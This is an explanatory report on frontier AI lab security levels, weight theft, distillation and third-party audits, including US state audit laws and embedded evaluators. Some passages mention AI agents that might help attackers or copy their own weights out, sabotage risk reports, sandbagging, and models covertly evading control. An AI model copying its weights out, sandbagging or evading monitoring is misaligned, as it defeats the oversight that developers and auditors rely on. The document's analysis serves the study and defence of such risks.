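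The buildings would follow part of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They would have shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Everyone would enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The company would divide its staff into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level.

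This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, procuring hardware and setting up staff vetting. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on that computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers' own security plans exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them has to approach the manufacturers during chip design.

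The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be capable of Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if current trends continue.

The draft also leaves some difficult questions unanswered. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Developers may also be unable to train one model across several sites if long-distance connections prove too easy for a state to attack. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements this is not an endorsement. The standard is not binding on any company.

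### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and should be required to.

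Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider without that access cannot count the copies of the weights or test the interfaces around them. The reviews are therefore better evidence of the companies' general position than of their exact security levels.

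Anthropic's own statements support much the same conclusion. According to Faisal, the company conceded in an August risk report that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several unknown flaws in one attack, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop them. Because RAND's SL3 includes insiders, leaving out the sophisticated ones would probably put Anthropic slightly short of SL3 by its own account. This admission is stronger evidence than an anonymous source because the company had no obvious reason to understate its security.

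Neither company appears to have broken a published promise by remaining near SL3. When Anthropic raised its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for more dangerous models, but it does not use RAND's levels. However, these commitments are modest compared with the companies' own view of the danger. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyberattacks, so a state that stole either would gain a tool that could break into well-defended networks.

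Other assessments fall in the same range. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company then met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. The difference might reflect improved security or a more generous reading of the scale. None of these assessments puts any company at SL4.

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). The hack was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Such programmes are one of RAND's SL2 measures, so the episode partly shows the system working as intended. Breaking into a company's systems is also very different from reaching its weights.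 Still, three people with a rival's AI model are far weaker than the criminal syndicates that SL3 should stop.

### What weight security leaves open

Perfect weight security would still leave a developer's research methods exposed. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than methods. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. A competitor with enough chips could use stolen methods to train a similar model without the original weights. Thiergart and colleagues include research and software among the assets that SL5 should protect, but this means applying the same controls to far more of the company.

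Distillation through the public product is even harder to prevent, because the attacker collects the model's answers much as a customer does. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about distillation in September 2026. A billion tokens of answers, at four bytes each, take up 4 gigabytes, or 0.4% of the size of a one-terabyte model. An attacker could download them in nine hours even at one megabit per second.

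Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. RAND's SL3 includes limits on each account's usage, automatic searches for suspicious patterns across accounts, and suspension of accounts that seem to be copying the model. An attacker can respond by spreading its questions over thousands of accounts, and strict limits would also annoy large, legitimate customers. Distillation is less useful to an attacker than theft, since the copy may lack some of the original's abilities and the attacker has to pay for the answers and the training. But the developer has no control over the copy's safeguards.

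AI agents are a new kind of insider. They write code, run experiments and manage systems close to the weights, but a company cannot interview them about debts or loyalties as it can employees. An agent might help an outside attacker who has manipulated it, or try to copy its own weights out. Two-person approval also offers less protection if both people let agents write and review the change. Aalok Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face incident, in which agents obtained and used stolen credentials, exposed deep flaws in frontier labs' cybersecurity.

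Many defences against human spies would also slow a misbehaving model. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a person or a model is sending it. Thiergart and colleagues rely on this overlap for now, and their first draft has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models.

Weight security has no purpose for a model whose developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Open models also affect the value of protecting closed ones. If a company keeps a dangerous model secret and a competitor publishes an equally capable one a year later, the security has delayed access to that capability by a year. The delay could be very useful to people preparing defences, but it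 would not justify the same expense as permanent protection. Fedasiuk (2026) describes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* how the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, revived many of these arguments in Washington in the summer of 2026.

### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

A few of the experts RAND consulted doubted that SL5 is achievable, claiming that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, which would make SL5 a waste of money. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. By then, the models that most need protection may already exist.

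The daily burden on researchers may matter even more than the money. They would lose access to the internet and much of their usual software, as well as the freedom to try out code directly on the weights. Rosen accepts that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow the development of AI models, Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. If only one company adopted these restrictions, it could fall behind its competitors, and its customers would see little benefit.

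Supporters reply that speed is worth little if a foreign government can steal the result. A company might spend billions to stay a year ahead and lose that lead in 13 minutes. They also point out that a developer does not have to protect everything at SL5. It could isolate the models it uses for its most sensitive research and run its public products on less dangerous models with weaker protection. This second argument is less convincing for a company that wants to sell its best model as soon as it is ready.

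Governments have a good reason to act on the competitive problem, because a rule that applied to every developer would not put any one of them at a disadvantage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Governments could also provide classified intelligence about attackers and better vetting of staff. But their involvement also has risks. RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

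The case for preparing for SL5 now is stronger than the case for switching to it now, because shielded buildings and secure chips take years to obtain, while a company can decide to disconnect a network much later. Early investment may waste some money if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, but a developer that waits until its models can automate AI research will have to protect them with whatever buildings, chips and vetted staff it already has.

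## Carrying out a third-party audit

A third-party audit could settle disputes such as the one over whether OpenAI and Anthropic meet SL3, because an auditor can examine records and systems that other outsiders have to guess about. The most detailed plan for such audits comes from Brundage and colleagues. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that advocates independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. These co-authors know the practical problems well, but their organisations would gain work and influence if audits became standard.

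### Agreeing the scope and the standard

The auditor and the company first agree in writing on which risks, systems and period the audit will cover. The audit can be narrow, covering only weight security, for example, as long as the report states what the audit left out and why. The auditor should be free to widen the scope if they find something worrying.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company even when they are testing one model, because a finding about one part can be correct and still give a false picture of the whole. They describe several ways this can happen:

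- The auditor examines the public flagship model, while staff use an internal version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions.
- The company keeps the same model but relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the test.
- The model refuses a harmful request in a chat but carries it out in small steps when other software links many requests together.
- The company defends its public product well and its stored weights badly.

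The auditor also examines the company's computing hardware and decision-making. Records of how the company used its chips can reveal an undisclosed training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document, under what deadline and with what incentives, helps the auditor judge how far to trust it.

The two sides also have to agree on a standard, which could be a law, an industry code or the company's own frontier AI framework. An act of the Illinois General Assembly combines the first and the last. From 2028, auditors will check whether a large developer complies with the act's rules on frameworks, which include a duty to follow its own framework. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to conduct an audit, not how safe a model has to be.

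### The four assurance levels

The scope also includes how much confidence the audit should provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and say their costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states |
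| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, record, decision or member of staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
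| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to defeat the checks |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own tests give the reported results when repeated, and that the company followed its release rules for a particular model. Audits at either level can uncover mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a well-planned deception.

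An AAL-3 auditor could state that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting secrets. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

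### Listing the claims and obtaining access

The auditor next lists the claims to verify, taking them from the company's framework, system cards and other statements. Each claim has to be specific enough to be proved false. An auditor can check "we repeated the biological tests on the final model", but "we thought about safety before release" would be true of almost any company. The auditor should also write down in advance what evidence would count for or against each claim, so that nobody can adjust the criteria after seeing the results.

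Different claims need different evidence. Documents such as minutes and release checklists show what the company decided, and interviews show whether staff work that way in practice. Logs are usually better evidence of what happened, because the company's systems create them as events occur, not for the audit. Access to a model's internals can help reveal sandbagging. Training records help the auditor look for undisclosed models, and a statistical signature of a model's outputs can help confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use.

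To check most claims about a company's conduct, an auditor needs logs and interviews more than access to the model's internals. Even full access to the weights would not reveal who had permission to copy them or whether a manager had overruled the safety team.

Companies can protect their secrets without refusing auditors access. The Illinois General Assembly's act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. Companies planning a merger similarly let a small "clean team" study sensitive material in a closed environment, and keep that team out of commercial decisions. An AI developer can also lend auditors monitored laptops or divide the most sensitive material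 among several auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want a second auditor with the same access to be able to reproduce the main steps of an audit. A strict ban on notes would make that hard. One compromise would be to keep the auditor's notes on the company's premises in a safe that only the auditor can open.

Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for auditors and developers to trust each other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs an evaluation inside a sealed part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

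A company that sees an auditor's private test questions could train its next model on them, so it should promise not to keep or use them. The auditor can also add distinctive dummy data to the questions and later check whether a model has learned it. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

### Testing one claim

If a company claims that "only staff who need the weights can reach them", the auditor first has to define the terms. "Staff" might include contractors, employees of a cloud provider and AI agents with their own credentials. "Weights" should cover checkpoints and backups as well as the released model. "Reach" could mean copying the file, running code on it or being able to grant oneself access. The claim also can't be tested unless the company has a written rule for who "needs" the weights.

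At AAL-1, the auditor reads the access policy, interviews the head of security and obtains a signed statement that the company follows the policy. This could expose an obvious gap, such as a policy that lets managers approve their own access. If it doesn't, the auditor can report that the policy is sensible and that nothing in the documents contradicts the claim, but still doesn't know whether anyone follows the policy.

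At AAL-2, the auditor examines the access grants, which are the records that give each person or account permission to use the weights. Suppose the company has 1,000 grants and the auditor picks 59 at random. For each one, the auditor looks for a valid approval and checks with personnel records and the person's manager that the current job requires access. All 59 are in order. If 5% of grants were improper, the chance of picking 59 proper ones in a row would be

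0.95^59 ≈ 0.048, or just under 5%.

With no exceptions among the 59 grants sampled, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all grants break the rule. A single exception would raise that upper limit to about 7.8%, and the auditor would then need a sample of 93 with no more than one exception to support the original 5%. The reason for an exception also matters, because one former employee with a working account may mean that the company never closes accounts when people leave.

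However, a limit of 5% is far too loose for weights. It would allow almost 50 improper grants out of 1,000, and a thief needs only one to steal the weights. If there were just one improper grant, a sample of 59 would have about a 6% chance of including it. Sampling is good for checking whether a routine process generally works, but the auditor should check every grant that allows someone to copy the weights. At a company that follows RAND's advice for SL3, no more than 20 people would have such a grant.

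Sampling also cannot detect access that is missing from the list. The auditor therefore has to test the controls directly, for example by trying to open the weights from an ordinary employee's account, searching the network for forgotten copies and checking which administrators could give themselves permission. If the controls also pass these tests, an AAL-2 auditor can report that the access rules worked in the areas examined during the audit period.

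At AAL-3, the auditor would see every grant, withdrawal and copy as it happened, instead of a sample. The auditor could also compare the company's list of copies with its storage and computing records, and read internal messages about exceptions to the rules. With this evidence, the auditor could support a much stronger conclusion, such as "every account that opened the weights this year had a current approval". The remaining danger is that someone has falsified the monitoring data. AAL-4 would address this with logs that reveal tampering, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

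### Corrections, the opinion and its expiry

The company then sees a draft and can correct factual errors. For example, if the auditor reported that an approval was missing, the company might find it in another system. But asking the auditor to describe a real exception as "minor" would be an attempt to influence the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and their own replies, and to send unresolved disputes to arbitration or a similar process that does not hold up the audit.

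The final report sets out the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. For the claim about weights, a careful opinion might read: "We found no exceptions in a random sample of 59 access grants. We did not examine backups held by the cloud provider." Without the second sentence, a reader would assume that the audit covered all copies.

Under the Illinois act, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain any material departure from the requirements, and list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The act gives state officials access to a redacted report, so they may find it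 hard to judge whether the redactions hide something important. Brundage and colleagues would give some regulators the full version.

An opinion should also state when it stops being valid. The opinion on access to the weights might last six months, or until the company opens a data centre, replaces its access system, gives AI agents new credentials or suffers a break-in. Brundage and colleagues want such changes to downgrade an opinion automatically until the auditor has reviewed them. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new audit. Illinois requires annual audits but does not require auditors to withdraw an opinion that becomes outdated between them.

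### What published reviews have found

METR has published several reviews of risk reports in which Anthropic argues that a particular danger from its models is low. METR mainly checks Anthropic's argument and evidence and does not build a complete case of its own.

The earliest of these reviews, from October 2025, concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage their users' work or oversight. Anthropic gave METR its draft report with and without redactions. METR (2025) then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance, which readers of the public version could not assess for themselves. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though their co-authors included METR employees.

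OpenAI also asked outside reviewers, including METR, to critique its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. They read earlier drafts, particularly the material on how far someone could increase the model's dangerous abilities through further training, and recommended changes.

In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in places.

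Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR, this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample, the survey's framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

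METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A pass-or-fail audit would have hidden this distinction. The miscounted answer also shows that even a document review can catch errors that a company's own checks have missed.

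Testing systems directly can reveal other problems. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for security and for monitoring AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading a description of those systems probably would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

Each of these exercises covered only one type of risk, one model's risk assessment or some of a company's systems, so they are much closer to AAL-1 than to the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. As of January 2026, those researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

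### Whether audits would work

The Boeing 737 MAX is a useful test of the main objections to audits. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who spoke up.

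Critics of AI audits point out that there is no settled standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has produced criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. The White House Accord even sets an earlier deadline for the auditor than for the standards. A company audited against its own framework can also make the audit easier by promising less in it.

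Auditors can answer many useful factual questions without a safety standard, such as who has access to the weights, whether the company followed its release rules or whether it miscounted a survey. The lack of a standard matters much more for an opinion that a model is "safe", and auditors should avoid giving one until there is an agreed threshold for acceptable risk. Standards are also not enough by themselves, since aviation had detailed ones and they did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. A federal bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan would create licensed "independent verification organizations", but a licence would help only if those organisations also had something meaningful to verify.

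Another objection is that audits turn into box-ticking, with companies producing whatever documents the checklist requires. This has happened in finance, where inspectors who review US auditors' work have repeatedly criticised a focus on procedure that can miss deeper problems. At Boeing, employees who felt under pressure knew of the relevant warning signs, which a review of completed forms could easily have missed.

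Auditors can reduce this danger by choosing some of their own methods, attacking the company's defences and interviewing engineers without their managers present. But these measures are expensive, and a company facing an audit deadline may prefer the checklist. This is a good reason for reports to describe what the auditor did.

The pace of AI development also makes auditing harder. METR's critical review of May 2026 covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview in April. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of that report but had not done so.

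Audits of governance and access controls stay useful for longer, since companies change these less often than their models. For findings that go out of date sooner, automated monitoring could alert the auditor to changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that a company's internal audit team can complement external evaluations. The team could keep checking controls between outside audits, although it is not independent enough to replace them. None of this would help much if a company released a far more capable model within weeks of the audit. The new model would need its own review before release, even if the audit's findings on governance still held.

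The most serious objection is that a favourable opinion may give customers and officials false comfort, even though the auditor examined only a small part of the company. In finance, the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a poor record of detecting fraud. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. Andersen had to audit work it had helped to design, a conflict of interest that more documents would not have solved.

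Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should state its assurance level and what the auditor did not examine. This would help specialists, but many people will hear only that a company "passed". That misunderstanding is most dangerous at AAL-1, where the auditor accepts most of the company's statements, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's certification. An AAL-1 audit is still useful if it leads to further investigation, but a government or customer that dropped other safeguards because of it could end up less safe than with no audit.

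## Choosing auditors and securing their independence

Outsiders can rely on an auditor only if it is willing to report bad news about the company. Under the White House Accord, six developers have until the end of December to hire auditors, and each will choose and pay its own, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen.

### What threatens independence

An auditor that relies on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client happy. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result solves only part of this problem, because the auditor can still lose next year's contract. The pressure may be greater in AI than in finance, because a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, while an auditor of frontier developers might have six and could lose a sixth of its income if one left.

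Some organisations avoid this problem by refusing payment, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. They depend on donors and may stay too small for the work. Alternatively, developers could contribute to a common fund that pays auditors a set fee. From January 2027 Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering its AI act, and a similar levy could pay for audits. But somebody would have to run the fund, and low fees would drive good auditors away.

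A company that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one or replace a strict one. A public body could assign auditors instead, though an assigned auditor may know less about the company's technology, and changing auditors often would let more people see the company's secrets. A contract of several years that the company cannot end over an unwelcome finding avoids both problems, but it gives the auditor time to become friendly with the staff.

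Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested changes of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions much more easily than anyone can repeat an audit of a frontier developer.

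Staff also move between developers and the organisations that test them, and an auditor who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because of conflicts of this kind. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. A common remedy is a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have examined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes waiting periods and disclosure of conflicts among its rules for outside assessors. However, waiting periods shrink an already small pool of specialists and don't address social ties.

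The company can also influence an audit by controlling what the auditor sees. It can respond slowly, provide a summary instead of the original logs, or call a document too sensitive to share. A legal right of access is the strongest remedy, but it increases the risk of leaks. Without such a right, an auditor can at least publish a list of what it requested and did not receive. This takes little effort, but readers learn only that something is missing.

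A company that controls publication can withhold evidence from the public even when the auditor has seen all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of the missing evidence in general terms. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, which is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company could reduce the problem by giving the full report to a regulator or a second auditor, though each extra copy could leak.

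### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The table summarises the audit clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the law and the main questions they leave open.

| Subject | What the act requires | What it leaves undefined |
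|---|---|---|
| Timing | An audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first counts as large, if that is later | When the auditor must finish |
| Scope | A check of compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and statements about risk | How deeply the auditor must test what the company states |
| Financial interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Whether this covers consulting contracts, free computing or shares that individual auditors own |
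| Payment | The company may pay, but not on terms that depend on the result | Whether the company may drop an auditor after a critical report |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | How much experience is enough, and who decides |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Who settles a dispute, and whether "materials" include staff interviews or the model itself |
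| Report | Whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations, its internal controls, the audit's methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest | How serious a breach can be before compliance is no longer substantial |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of the company receiving it, with a redacted copy for the state | Who checks that the redactions are justified |

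The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section of the act that the audit does not cover, so an auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. The auditor would still look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the company's framework must explain this and the company must follow its framework.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an AAL-2 audit could cost more than the first fine, so a developer might save money by skipping it. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fines.

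Companies also have legal reasons to prefer a bland report. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies to audits. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory. A trial would help an honest company fix problems early, but it would also let a company find out which auditor is easiest to satisfy.

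The act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois officials designate as equivalent. The federal standard would have to include audits and incident reporting at least as strict as the state's, so the Accord would not qualify in its present form.

### California's two laws

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates an official designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry.

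SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls the designated auditors "independent verification organisations". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them and procedures for suspending or removing them. In setting the criteria, it must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. These organisations may accept payment at reasonable market rates, but not payment that depends on their findings. They must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

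CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official summary of the registry law. The agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors or refer them to the Attorney General. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit and disqualified auditors whom the company had employed in the 12 months before it. Lawmakers dropped both rules, so an auditor can now join the company as soon as the audit ends.

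SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its published framework would count, because California requires developers to follow their frameworks. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon probably would not count unless the test was part of such a check. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, many organisations that now test frontier models could continue testing them without registering or following the registry's independence rules.

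OpenAI and Anthropic supported the legislation. Gizmodo described the bills as approved by the industry and reported that OpenAI also wanted compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and managing risk. The companies' support is weak evidence that the laws will constrain them, since the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary. The law still gives companies some incentive to commission an audit, because a court may consider a completed audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

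The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 in a letter of 25 August. It argued that California might create rules that diverge from international ones, although a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published more than 20 AI standards. It also feared that the lawsuit provision would pressure companies to buy supposedly voluntary audits, and complained that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors.

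The worry about fragmentation has some basis. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend its own licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. But SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept equivalent audits done for other purposes. The objection about experience is more persuasive, although any strict minimum level of experience would exclude nearly all auditors until more organisations have audited a frontier developer. The trade group prefers impact assessments and internal risk management, but these would leave the company to judge itself.

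### Assessors inside the companies

While the states write their rules, developers have started letting outsiders work in their offices. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside models.

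| Arrangement | Access | Scope | Redaction | Delay | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Anthropic cannot veto a report | METR publishes its own assessments and may criticise redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | OpenAI may request one | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations |
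| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of its monitoring | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | METR publishes its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request one | Its own report, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
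| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the broadest and the most likely to reveal an incident that the company missed or a policy that staff ignore. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement. The report's examples of what Anthropic may redact are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment of AI-assisted research, published three weeks later. Either the narrower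 limits did not apply to that assessment, or they allow Anthropic to redact more than the examples suggest.

The OpenAI arrangements are each narrower in scope. Apollo Research could find that training had rewarded models for evading control, or that OpenAI's monitoring would miss such behavior. It would not learn whether a model helps with biological weapons or how well the company protects its weights. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. An engineer's warning might therefore guide the investigation without appearing in the report. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

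METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover one training run, within which METR will set its own priorities. The assessment could uncover failures in that run that the company's own tests missed, but it would reveal little about other runs or about how managers respond to a bad result.

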